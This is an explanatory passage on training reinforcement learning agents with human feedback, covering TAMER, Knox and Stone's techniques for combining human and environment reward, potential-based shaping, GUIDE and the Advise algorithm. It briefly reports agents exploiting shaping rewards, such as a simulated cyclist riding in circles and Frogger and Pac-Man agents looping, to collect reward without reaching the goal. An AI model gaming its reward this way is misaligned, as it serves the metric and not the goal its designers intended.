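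Nineteen people trained the mountain car, four of them without a background in computer science. They first drove the car themselves until they knew a good strategy. Each then trained three agents, the first as practice, for up to 20 trips to the goal per agent. Knox and Stone compared the results with Sarsa(λ), a standard method similar to Q-learning that uses eligibility traces. They tuned one Sarsa(λ) agent to do as well as possible over its first 3 trips and another over its first 20.

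The human-trained cars were faster on average than the 3-trip agent throughout. They also beat the 20-trip agent on the first five trips, and then the two were about equal. Results again varied by trainer. Cars taught by the best five trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-trip agent. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

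TAMER's advantage was smaller than in Tetris, but the comparison was also less favorable to TAMER. The researchers tuned the Sarsa agents by changing one setting at a time and testing the results, for fifty or more rounds. The Sarsa agents' totals don't include that practice, though someone with a new task and a real car would have to do it too.

Both groups of agents lost their early lead over self-taught programs. The gap was enormous in Tetris, and trainers giving up after five games explains only part of it. One self-taught program that described the board with the same 22 numbers eventually cleared nearly 349,000 lines per game, so those numbers were enough for excellent play. Knox and Stone suspected that their learning rule was partly responsible, since it made small corrections of a fixed relative size and had already worked poorly for Q-learning in Tetris. They also thought that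 a weighted sum of the numbers might describe a good policy but fail to predict a person's feedback.

By 2010 Knox and Stone had publicly demonstrated an improved agent. *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* reports, anecdotally, that its final scores were five to ten times those of the first program. That would be roughly 330 to 660 lines per game, so the first program had evidently limited its trainers' results. The new scores were still only about a thousandth of the self-taught record of 586,000. Agents learned faster at first from human feedback but eventually performed better with coded rewards, so Knox and Stone (2010) set out to use both in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. Others kept to human feedback and changed the model. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues did this in *Deep TAMER*, which handles much richer descriptions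 of the state, such as images.

### When trainers don't behave as expected

TAMER works well if people's feedback already accounts for an action's long-term effects, is consistent, and doesn't depend on how skilled the agent has become. Real trainers fall short on all three conditions, and each shortfall has different results.

A trainer on the nine-square floor might give feedback the way the designer coded the reward, saying "good" only when the robot enters the dock. H then contains positive entries only for moves into the dock. The robot goes in when it is next to the dock, but everywhere else its predictions are all 0 and it wanders at random, however often the trainer repeats the lesson. A Q-learner given the same feedback would gradually learn the whole route. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) makes the general point that TAMER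 learns a bad policy from trainers who reward immediate results, because it assumes that they have already taken the future into account.

A trainer can also misjudge an action's long-term effects. Someone who doesn't see the point of sacrificing a piece in checkers will punish the sacrifice. Since the agent ignores the environment reward, it can't learn from winning games that the trainer was mistaken.

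Inconsistent feedback does less damage if the mistakes are random. Suppose a trainer hits the wrong key one time in ten. With a low learning rate, the prediction for a good move settles near 0.8 instead of 1, and the prediction for a bad move near −0.8 instead of −1. The good move still has the higher prediction, so the agent still chooses it, but it needs more presses to learn. Knox and colleagues also noticed that trainers don't usually have one exact policy in mind and are happy with any of several that seem good enough. If a trainer praises moving up on one run and moving right on the next, both moves end up with high predictions, and on the nine squares both lead to the dock.

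Mistakes that follow a pattern don't cancel out. When Sophie's trainers rewarded an empty bowl to suggest that Sophie pick it up, the program credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done. TAMER has the same weakness because it also credits feedback only to past actions. Knox and Stone dealt with this by telling mountain-car trainers not to give feedback on anything that hadn't happened yet. That may work for 20 trips in a laboratory, but people have to suppress something most of Sophie's trainers did unprompted.

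Trainers may raise their standards as the agent improves, as clicker trainers do on purpose. A model that gave equal weight to all the feedback would keep rating the early attempts highly. TAMER's step-by-step corrections give more weight to recent feedback, so H can follow the trainer's rising standards, but only where new feedback arrives. In states that the agent hasn't visited for a while, H still reflects the trainer's earlier, lower standards.

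Withholding praise doesn't stop the agent from repeating a mediocre move either, because TAMER skips the update when the trainer gives no feedback. With a learning rate of 0.5, a move that has earned two presses of "good" has a value of 0.75, and the agent keeps choosing it over untried moves at 0. The trainer has to press "bad" for a move that used to earn praise. One press lowers its value to −0.125, below the untried moves, so the agent tries something else.

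Knox and Stone had not yet tested whether trainers' standards rise. They pointed to Cobot, whose users gave less feedback over time, but that does not show that the users expected more. They also worried about trainers whose standards stay too low, and warned their mountain-car trainers that "merely getting the car to the goal is not good enough". Once a trainer is satisfied and stops pressing keys, H stops changing and the agent improves no further.

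## How can human feedback be combined with the environment's own reward?

Knox and Stone combined human feedback with the environment's reward. The trainer was meant to get the agent past the early stage, when an agent learning on its own mostly makes mistakes, and the environment's reward was then meant to improve the agent beyond what the trainer could teach.

Knox and Stone saw human feedback and environment reward as complementary. Human feedback is rich in information because every button press separates good behaviour from bad, but people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. The environment reward carries much less information, but Knox and Stone call it flawless by definition, because the task is to collect as much of it as possible.

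Under this definition, when the two signals disagree, the combined method, TAMER+RL, follows the environment reward, whereas plain TAMER follows the trainer. The trainer's influence in TAMER+RL has to fade so that it can't distort the final policy. The method therefore suits tasks for which someone has already coded the goal correctly. If the coded reward is wrong, the trainer can only delay the agent from learning the wrong behavior.

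In the simplest version, the two kinds of learning happen one after the other. A person first trains a TAMER agent, and its model of human reward, H, then stays fixed. A reinforcement learning algorithm next learns action values from the environment reward, using H to guide learning. Knox and Stone used Sarsa(λ), which they had earlier compared with TAMER in mountain car.

### Four ways to use the trainer's model

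Knox and Stone (2012) named the four techniques for using H that proved successful in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*. In the formulas, R is the environment reward, s is the state, a is the action, and β (beta) is a number that sets how much H counts.

| Technique | Formula | What H affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learn from R(s, a) + β × H(s, a) | Learning |
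| Q augmentation | Use Q(s, a) + β × H(s, a) wherever the program would use Q | Choosing and learning |
| Action biasing | Use Q(s, a) + β × H(s, a) only to choose an action | Choosing |
| Control sharing | With probability β, take the action with the highest H; otherwise choose as usual | Choosing |

In mountain car, the environment reward is −1 for every step that doesn't reach the goal, so a Q of −40 means that the agent expects to need about 40 more steps. Suppose Q is −40 for accelerating right and −42 for accelerating left. Without help, the agent would accelerate right. But its trainer has taught it that right is bad here (H = −1) and left is good (H = +1). With action biasing and a β of 2, the agent compares

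right: −40 + 2 × (−1) = −42

left: −42 + 2 × (+1) = −40

and accelerates left. The choice has flipped, but the learned values are still −40 and −42. The program then updates the value for accelerating left from the environment reward alone. If the trainer was right, that value rises until the agent would choose the action without help.

If the trainer was wrong, the mistake lasts only while β is large enough for H to change the agent's choice, which in this example means above 1. Knox and Stone multiplied β by 0.98 after every trip to the goal, so a β of 2 would fall below 1 after 35 trips.

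Control sharing with a β of 0.3 would make the agent accelerate left 30% of the time and let it choose as usual the rest of the time. Q augmentation would lead to the same choice as action biasing, but the program would also use the two sums in place of Q when calculating how much to correct its values.

Reward shaping wouldn't change this choice. The agent would accelerate right and receive −1 + 2 × (−1), or −3, instead of −1. It would try something else only after such penalties had lowered the value for accelerating right. Sophie, the kitchen robot, learned in a similar way, but its program added the trainer's actual rewards to the environment reward. Knox and Stone add H's predictions, which are available on every step, even when the trainer is absent.

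### Which extra rewards are safe?

Adding a reward to speed up learning can change what the agent learns to do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the standard example, from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, repeatedly collecting the reward without ever reaching the goal. Such a loop is called a positive reward cycle.

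Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can't cause this. The designer first gives every state a number, its potential, written Φ (phi). The extra reward for a move is then

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

so the agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from the distance to the goal or from subgoals along the way.

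On the nine-square floor, suppose the potential is 1 in the starting corner and rises by 1 with each move closer to the dock. The dock itself has a potential of 0, for a reason that will become clear. With γ at 0.9, a robot that takes a shortest route receives these extra rewards:

| Move | Potential before and after | Extra reward | Value discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, then 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
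| Second | 2, then 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Third | 3, then 4 | 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Fourth, into the dock | 4, then 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −2.916 |
| Total | | | −1 |

The total equals minus the starting potential, because the potentials of the squares between the first and the last cancel, and the last square's potential is 0. For example, when the robot enters the second square, that square's potential of 2 adds 0.9 × 2 to the total. Leaving the square one move later subtracts 2, which discounting reduces to 0.9 × 2.

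The extra rewards on any other route to the dock therefore also total −1. If the robot steps up, goes back down and then takes the shortest route, it makes six moves, and its extra rewards still total −1. Since this total is the same for every route, the extra reward can't change which route is best. It can still help the robot learn, because the first three moves now bring immediate rewards.

Bahrpeyma describes a result that Wiewiora proved in 2003. For Q-learning with a table, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on behaviour as starting each table entry at its state's potential instead of at zero. The extra reward therefore acts as an initial guess that experience can correct.

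Raw human feedback doesn't meet the condition. Suppose the trainer presses "good" when the robot steps up from the corner and "bad" when it steps back down. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two presses are worth 1 + 0.9 × (−1), or 0.1, so the robot gains a little reward on every lap. With the potentials above, it loses 0.19 on the same lap. If the trainer praises the step up and says nothing about the step back, the robot gains 1 per lap. More than two thirds of the rewards from Sophie's trainers were positive, so unbalanced feedback like this is probably common.

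Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based rewards are the only kind that is safe in every task. Bahrpeyma points out that people often read too much into this. Other extra rewards may still be safe in a particular task, but a designer who knows nothing more about the task has no guarantee that they are.

Knox and Stone avoided the condition by letting β shrink. The proof concerns an extra reward that stays the same, whereas theirs fades until only the environment reward is left. This preserves the agent's goal in the long run, but the extra reward can still change its behaviour for the worse before it fades. Action biasing and control sharing avoid the problem because neither changes the reward.

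### Eight techniques, two trainers and a hill

Knox and Stone tested eight techniques in their first experiments, in 2010. Besides the four in the table, they tried feeding H's prediction to the learner as an extra input, setting the initial Q-values to a multiple of H, and adding an action that meant "choose the action with H's highest prediction". The eighth used H's highest prediction in each state as that state's potential.

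The researchers tested all eight techniques in mountain car with models from two of the 19 people who had trained the car earlier, one ranked near the middle and the other the best. Each agent made 500 trips, and they repeated this at least 30 times for every technique. They compared the agents' average performance over all trips and over the last 100 with that of Sarsa(λ) alone and of a TAMER agent that simply followed H.

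The four techniques in the table beat Sarsa(λ) alone on both measures, with either trainer's model. Action biasing had the best average over all 500 trips. Following H alone was harder to beat with the best trainer's model, which was already good from the first trip, and only action biasing and control sharing did better over the whole run. Knox and Stone also let Sarsa(λ) practise alone for 1,000 trips, and nearly all the combinations that had ended ahead of it after 500 trips were still better.

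These results depended on the agent's starting values. Sarsa(λ) alone did best when all its Q-values started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step earns a reward of −1. Any action the agent tries then turns out worse than expected, so it tries the others, which helps it explore. But with a trainer's guidance, the agent mostly tries the actions the trainer likes. Their values drop while the untried bad actions stay at 0, so the good actions end up looking worse than the bad ones. Knox and Stone solved this by starting the values at about −120, roughly the total reward for a slow but successful trip. Good actions then rise in value when the agent tries them. The researchers still compared their results with the optimistic version of Sarsa(λ), which was the stronger baseline.

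The extra input and the extra action did worst. Knox and Stone suspect that both changed the learner so much that its carefully tuned settings no longer suited it. Turning H into a potential had almost no effect, which is disappointing because that technique was closest to the one with a proof behind it. Their explanation is that a trainer's feedback ranks the actions within a state but gives little information about which states are better. On the nine-square floor, a trainer who praises the right move equally on every square gives each square a highest prediction of about 1. The potential is then nearly the same on every square, so it can't guide the robot. The trainers had also been teaching TAMER agents, which compare only actions, and may have adapted to that.

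By 2012, Knox and Stone had tried the four successful techniques on a second task, cart pole, where a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The environment reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up. One of the two researchers trained the model. Action biasing and control sharing again beat both Sarsa(λ) and the TAMER agent on both measures, and Q augmentation also beat them by a smaller margin. Reward shaping made no significant difference to Sarsa(λ), even at the best β they tried.

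Another weakness of the 2010 experiments was that Knox and Stone tried several values of β for each technique and reported the best. Someone with a new task and an expensive robot can't do that. So in 2012 they measured how each technique performed over a wide range of β. They looked at how badly the worst value performed, how many values helped, and whether the same values worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again performed best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

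The techniques did better the more directly they guided the agent's choices, and worse the more they interfered with its learning. This was unexpected, because researchers had mostly suggested combining human and environment rewards through reward shaping. Knox and Stone's explanation is convincing. A shaping reward is meant to steer the agent towards promising actions, but it does this indirectly, by giving the agent false information about what those actions are worth. Action biasing steers the agent just as well and lets it learn the true values from experience. Researchers have since compared action biasing and control sharing with Advise, a method that uses each press as evidence about which action is right.

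However, the evidence comes from only three trainers: an average one, the best of 19, and a researcher who had designed the method. Repeating a run 30 or 40 times shows how much chance affects the learning program, but every run used a model of feedback from one of these three people. Trainers in the earlier TAMER studies varied enormously, and these experiments don't show how well the techniques work with a bad one.

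### Letting the trainer step in at any time

Finishing the human training first makes sense if the agent can practise cheaply in a simulator before it starts the costly real task. But the trainer can correct bad habits that the agent picks up later only if it learns from human feedback and the environment's reward at the same time.

A fixed schedule for β then no longer works. If β shrinks by 2% per trip, it falls to 30% of its initial value after 60 trips and below 2% after 200, so a trainer who arrives late has hardly any influence. At the start, when β is highest, H may be untrained. The schedule also uses the same β in every situation, although the trainer may have taught the car only what to do on the left-hand slope.

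Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, replaced the schedule with a set of eligibility traces. Here the traces record in which situations the trainer has recently been active, instead of what the agent did. The program describes each situation by a list of features, f, each between 0 and 1, and keeps one trace, e, per feature. It then calculates

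β = c × (e · f) / |f|

where e · f means multiplying each trace by its feature and adding up the results, |f| is the sum of the features, and c is a constant that sets the greatest possible influence. The fraction is an average of the traces that gives more weight to the features that are strongest in the current situation. It is 1 where the trainer has just been teaching intensively and 0 where the trainer has never been.

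A simplified car might have only three features, for the left slope, the valley floor and the right slope. When the car is low on the left slope, the feature values are 1, 0.5 and 0. In the 2012 version, every step during training adds 0.2 times each feature to its trace, up to a maximum of 1. After three training steps there, the traces are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The fraction is (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.5. With c at 100, the value Knox and Stone used for action biasing in mountain car, β is 50. Low on the right slope, where the features are 0, 0.5 and 1, the fraction is only (0.3 × 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.1, and β is 10. The trainer's feedback therefore has the most influence near where they gave it. Whenever training stops, all the traces shrink a little on each step, and control returns to the learned Q-values.

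In the 2011 version, a trace rose only when the trainer gave feedback. In the 2012 version, the trainer had a button to switch training on and off, and the traces rose the whole time training was on. A trainer could switch training off to watch the car without affecting it, but leaving it on increased H's influence even if the trainer gave no feedback.

In 2011, Knox and colleagues tested action biasing and reward shaping in 120 sessions, with two of the three researchers acting as trainers. They trained the agent for ten trips, beginning at the start or after 20 or 60 trips, and the agent then continued alone until it had made 500 trips in total. Action biasing did significantly better than Sarsa(λ) alone for all three starting times, but its advantage is doubtful for the group that started after 60 trips. The trained agents happened to get easier starting positions, and after the researchers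 corrected for this, the error margins for that group and Sarsa(λ) overlapped slightly.

Reward shaping helped during training, but performance collapsed within 50 trips after the trainer left and took about 100 trips to recover. Averaged over the run, agents with reward shaping needed more than 130 steps per trip, while agents with action biasing needed about 100.

Knox and colleagues use the discount factor to explain why action biasing worked better than reward shaping. When a program adds H to the reward, it learns the sum of future environment reward and future human reward, both discounted by the same γ. In mountain car γ was 1, so praise that the agent expected fifty steps later counted in full. If the program used a separate discount factor of 0 for the human part, that part would shrink to H's prediction for the current action. The agent would then choose actions by Q plus H, which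 is action biasing. Reward shaping and action biasing are therefore two ends of a scale that measures how much future human reward counts.

This fits Knox and Stone's earlier argument for looking no further than the next press. The timing of the collapse also supports that argument, since the program needs many trips to carry H's predictions back from later steps to earlier ones. But the weight given to the trainer's feedback was also fading during those trips. The values the agent had learned when praise counted heavily were therefore becoming wrong, which may have contributed to the collapse.

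The 2011 sessions also contain the best evidence on flawed guidance. Some of them produced a model that would have kept a plain TAMER agent going back and forth forever from certain starting positions. When these models were combined with Sarsa(λ) through action biasing, trips averaged 99 to 103 steps, compared with 98 to 104 for models without this flaw. The environment reward evidently corrected the mistake, though the trainer was an expert and the models were otherwise good.

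The 2012 study tested action biasing and control sharing in mountain car and cart pole. One of the researchers did all the training, beginning either at the start of a run or partway through (after 20 trips in mountain car or 25 attempts in cart pole). A session took about 8 minutes in mountain car and 15 in cart pole, and the researcher had to give new feedback each time, so there were only three runs per condition.

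Both techniques beat Sarsa(λ) in all conditions, but there were too few runs for any of the differences to reach statistical significance. The lead was least clear in cart pole with a late start, where control sharing still earned almost twice the reward of Sarsa(λ) alone. However, control sharing makes the agent switch abruptly between two policies, which is a drawback while a person is watching, because trainers find it hard to judge an agent that does several good and bad things in quick succession.

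Agents trained from the start collected more reward overall because they had the benefit of training for longer. Knox and Stone also asked whether a trainer who arrives late should build on what the agent has learned or wipe its memory first. They compared agents only on the attempts from the start of training onwards. Agents that already had 20 or 25 attempts' experience did better than beginners in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, even though they were trained for fewer attempts. Knox and Stone say their results "conclusively" show the benefit of late training. That is too strong for a study with three runs per condition and one expert trainer, but the direction of the results is consistent.

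### Mixing the two rewards since then

Later researchers took up action biasing first. Knox and Stone mention that it helped again in Mohan Sridharan's work on a simulated football exercise. Sridharan set β by how often H and the learned values agreed on the best action, giving the human more weight when they agreed more often. This rule is cautious because it gives the trainer the least weight when the agent most needs correction.

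DQN-TAMER, from 2018, used action biasing with deep neural networks for both H and Q, and reduced the weight given to human feedback over time. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), DQN-TAMER did slightly better than the methods its designers compared it with. But the feedback in these comparisons came from simulated trainers, which may not resemble real ones.

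*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) also steers the agent's choices and lets the environment reward alone define success. The trainer says how to improve an action, for example "more to the left", and a model learns to predict these corrections. In every second training episode, the program corrects the agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The agent learns from the results, and the corrections stop after a set number of episodes.

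In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 corrections reduced the training needed by about a third. In a navigation task, a four-legged robot received a reward only for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions. Reinforcement learning alone made no progress on this task, but it succeeded with 350 to 500 corrections. Knox and Stone had expected human feedback to help most in tasks like this, where the agent has to explore for a long time before its reward differs from that of an agent doing badly.

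Schiavi and colleagues also trained the same agents with the labels "good" and "bad". Matching the effect of corrections took about five times as many labels in billiards and almost ten times as many in navigation. A correction such as "more to the left" indicates where to look next, whereas "bad" only rules out one direction. The trainers in this comparison were programs that always had the right answer. In a final test, the researchers gave 500 corrections themselves in under 40 minutes, and a robot trained this way crossed real obstacle courses with few collisions.

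Potential-based rewards have helped less on difficult tasks than their proof might suggest. In 2023, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared them with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot. They sped up learning only marginally, but their size mattered much less than that of ordinary shaping rewards. That is a practical advantage, given how much trouble Knox and Stone had choosing β.

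A potential may also change during training, such as when a trainer's standards rise. Bahrpeyma explains that the terms still cancel if the program uses the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives. But many current agents store their experiences and learn from them again later. If the program then combines an old potential for the departure with a newly revised one for the arrival, the terms don't cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof also doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns when its rewards keep changing.

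The largest study with real trainers nevertheless went back to adding the two rewards. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people without special training each watched agents learn to bowl, find a treasure in a maze, and catch an opponent in hide-and-seek. They rated the agent continuously by moving the mouse up and down a scale, instead of pressing keys. The program turned each rating into a reward and added it to the environment reward. Meanwhile, a second model learned to imitate the trainer's ratings, and it replaced the trainer after at most ten minutes. The agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same learning program and no human.

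Zhang and colleagues' result does not necessarily contradict the finding that reward shaping is the weakest of the four techniques, because they compared their system with standard reinforcement learning, feedback alone and expert-designed rewards, but not with action biasing. Their tasks also differed from mountain car in ways that favour reward shaping. An episode in the maze lasted at most 15 seconds, which left the agent little time to accumulate praise, and the stand-in kept giving ratings, so the agent never lost the human reward. The drawback is that what the agent learns no longer depends on the environment reward alone. If the trainer has a bad idea of how to search a maze, the stand-in will keep rewarding it.

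Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used the recorded ratings of the same 50 people to build a better stand-in for a human trainer. They suspected that trainers first reward an agent just for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal, so the same behaviour gets a high rating early and a low one later. Their plots show similar behaviour with very different ratings. Shifting standards would produce this pattern, but so would careless rating throughout.

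Their remedy helps somewhat with either problem. The program compares only ratings given within the same five seconds, because the trainer's standards hardly change in that time. It forms 45 pairs from ten consecutive ratings and records which moment in each pair the trainer preferred, or a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. The stand-in then learns to predict these preferences instead of the ratings. This worked better than predicting the ratings directly when a trainer's feedback was good, and combining the models of all the trainers by a vote helped when the feedback was poor. In the more complex tasks, agents that learned from the vote outperformed agents with a reward designed by experts, whose performance Zhang and colleagues had treated as the upper limit for their method.

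## Should "right" and "wrong" be read as numbers or as evidence?

All of Knox and Stone's techniques turn a key press into a number, such as +1 for "good". *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) argues that the choice of number is arbitrary. In the paper's Pac-Man game, the agent earns 500 points for winning and 10 for each food pellet. When a trainer says "yes, that's right", the words don't show whether the praise should be worth 1 point or 100. The designer has to find a workable value by trial and error, and start again for the next game.

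Like Loftin and colleagues in the rat game, Griffith and colleagues instead treat each label as evidence. Their program calculates how likely each action is to be the best, given all the labels so far. They named their algorithm Advise and the general approach "policy shaping". The second name has since become ambiguous, because *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) uses it for a wider category that includes some of Knox and Stone's techniques.

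*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) also argues that treating feedback as reward demands more of the trainer. If the agent adds up feedback as reward, the trainer has to make sure that the punishment for a mistake outweighs all the praise for repairing it. Otherwise the agent can gain reward overall by making the mistake and then repairing it. A trainer who only judges whether each action was right doesn't have to balance punishment against praise. Other researchers have run experiments to test whether people actually mean their feedback as such judgments.

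### From labels to probabilities

Advise needs one number about the trainer, the consistency C, which is the chance that a label is correct. Suppose the trainer has labelled an action "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If the action is good, each "right" had a probability of C and each "wrong" a probability of 1 − C. Together the labels had a probability of

C^r × (1 − C)^w

If the action is bad, C and 1 − C change places:

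(1 − C)^r × C^w

Before any labels arrive, the program treats "good" and "bad" as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is good is then the first expression divided by the sum of the two. Dividing top and bottom by C^w × (1 − C)^w simplifies this to

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

where d is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. With C at 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8, and two give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. A "wrong" cancels a "right".

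Only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, so ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones also give 0.94. That is correct if C really is 0.8. But a trainer who is correct 80% of the time would rarely produce such an even split, so the labels are a reason to doubt the value of C, which the basic version of Advise takes as given.

This formula allows several actions in a state to be good, so a label on one action doesn't affect the others. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer has a single best action in mind. The probability that action a is the best one is then proportional to

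C^(d of a) × (1 − C)^(sum of d over all other actions)

Suppose a robot can move in four directions and the trainer labels one move "right" once. With C at 0.8, that move gets a weight of 0.8 and each of the others gets 0.2, so its probability is 0.8 / 1.4, or 57%. Under the first formula, the labelled move gets 0.8 and the others stay at 0.5, so a program choosing in proportion to those numbers would pick the labelled move only 35% of the time.

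In their published reply to the paper's NIPS reviews, Griffith and colleagues explain that they assumed a single best action because a "yes" to one action then also counts as a "no" to the rest, so each label provides more information. If a trainer approves of two actions, both still overtake the bad ones, but more slowly.

### Combining the labels with experience

The agent also learns from the environment reward through Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a bell curve of plausible values for each Q instead of a single number. The program repeatedly draws one value from each action's curve and counts how often each action's value is highest. If action A's value is highest in 30% of the draws and action B's in 70%, the learned policy is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B.

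Suppose the trainer has labelled A "right" twice and has not labelled B. With C at 0.8, the feedback gives 0.94 for A and 0.06 for B. Advise multiplies the two sources:

A: 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.282

B: 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042

Dividing each by their sum, 0.324, gives 0.87 for A and 0.13 for B. As with action biasing, this changes the agent's choice but not its learned Q-values.

One reviewer objected that multiplying gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable. The reply was that the probabilities already account for reliability, and the arithmetic supports this. If C is only 0.55, the same two labels raise A from 0.3 to 0.39, and if C is 0.5, they have no effect. Experience can also outweigh the trainer. If the agent is 99.9% sure of B, two labels at a C of 0.8 raise A to only 1.6%. Advise therefore doesn't need a schedule for reducing the trainer's influence, like the one Knox and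 Stone used for β.

### Pac-Man and Frogger with simulated trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. Their Pac-Man had a five-by-five grid with two pellets and one ghost. In Frogger, a frog had to cross a four-by-four grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. Winning either game added 500 points, losing subtracted 500, and every step subtracted 1.

A person marked the best action in every state, and a simulated trainer then gave feedback based on those choices. This let the researchers set how often the trainer gave feedback and how often it was correct. Where several actions were equally good, they took 10 points off all but one, which made the games fit the assumption that each state has a single best action.

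"Policy Shaping" compared Advise with versions of action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping that stored the labels in a table. The scores below cover 300 games and are averaged over 500 runs. They are scaled relative to the highest total reward possible in the game, and a score of 0 means the agent did as well as Bayesian Q-learning without a trainer.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
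|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: on every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Infrequent: on 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Inconsistent: on every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
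| Moderate: on 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The table in the paper prints the settings for infrequent and inconsistent feedback the wrong way round, as its text and learning curves make clear.)

Advise had the highest score in six of the eight cases, and with ideal feedback it was well ahead in both games. With inconsistent feedback it gained nothing and lost almost nothing, while control sharing collapsed in Pac-Man because of its settings. A single label was enough to let the feedback fully determine the agent's choice, and that influence then shrank by only a thousandth per step, so the agent kept following advice little better than a coin toss. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a similar pattern in simulations with inconsistent feedback,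 where control sharing failed to converge and the other three of Knox and Stone's techniques did far worse than Q-learning alone.

Action biasing scored clearly higher in one case, Pac-Man with moderate feedback (0.25 against 0.13). Griffith and colleagues think action biasing gave the feedback too much influence, but that labels were frequent enough for this to push the agent toward the goal without trapping it in loops. Its lead of 0.03 in the inconsistent Frogger case is well within the variation between runs.

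The comparison favours Advise in one respect. Advise received the true value of C in every condition, whereas the researchers tuned the other methods for ideal feedback and kept those settings throughout. They argue that knowing C wouldn't have told them how to set the other methods' parameters. They also tested action biasing in Pac-Man with each label worth 0, 500 or 1,000 points. The 1,000-point version learned faster than the agent without a trainer when feedback was moderate, but far more slowly when it was inconsistent. With inconsistent feedback, 0 points worked best, which means ignoring the trainer. A well-tuned action-biasing agent would therefore have roughly tied with Advise in that condition, but only if its designer had known how unreliable the trainer was.

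Reward shaping had a different problem in Frogger, where any label worth more than 1 point could trap the agent in an endless loop. In Pac-Man, the agent also moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost chased it away.

Advise's practical advantage was clearest in a larger version of Frogger, with four cars and 33,360 states. With the old settings and moderate feedback, Advise still learned faster than the agent without a trainer, while the other three methods made almost no difference. Under those settings, a single label's influence runs out after 1,000 steps, and in a game this size the agent may not return to the same state before then. Slower fading would help, but someone would have to find the new values.

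In the abstract of the shorter version of their paper, Griffith and colleagues claim only that Advise performs similarly to the best existing methods and copes better with a noisy trainer. This describes the table more fairly than their claim in the longer version that Advise outperforms those methods.

### Is a count of labels just another value?

Reviewers also objected that Advise turns labels into a value by subtracting the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones, which is the practice Griffith and colleagues criticise. They replied that this difference, d, is used only to estimate how likely an action is to be the best. It isn't an estimate of future reward, and it never mixes with the values inside the learning algorithm.

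The reviewer has a stronger case than this answer suggests. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) gives the single-best formula as C^d × (1 − C)^(−d), which equals (C / (1 − C))^d. When C is 0.8, each "right" multiplies an action's weight by 4 and each "wrong" divides it by 4.

Many agents choose actions by a softmax rule, which gives each action a weight of e^(Q/T), where the temperature T sets how random the choice is. Multiplying this weight by 4 has the same effect as adding T × ln 4, or about 1.39 × T, to Q. For such an agent, Advise is a form of action biasing with a fixed bonus per label.

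Because the bonus affects only the current choice, Bahrpeyma classes Advise as guidance for the policy and not as an added reward. Advise differs from ordinary action biasing because a designer can measure C, which describes the trainer, but has to guess the bonus in action biasing.

But Advise still requires some guesswork. In the softmax example, the size of the bonus in points depends on T, which someone has to choose. Griffith and colleagues had a similar problem because the uncertainty in Bayesian Q-learning shrank too quickly. They corrected this by hand with an exploration setting, which was 0.5 in Pac-Man and 0.0001 in Frogger. All the methods they compared used the same corrected learner, so this didn't bias the comparison. But their claim that Advise has only one parameter doesn't count the tuning needed for the action probabilities learned from reward, which Advise multiplies by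 those from feedback.

### Where does C come from?

Griffith and colleagues also tested what happens if the designer sets C, the probability that the trainer's feedback is correct, to the wrong value. The simulated trainer was correct 80% of the time. With C set to 55%, the agent learned about as slowly as it did without feedback. With C set to 100%, it learned faster than with the correct value.

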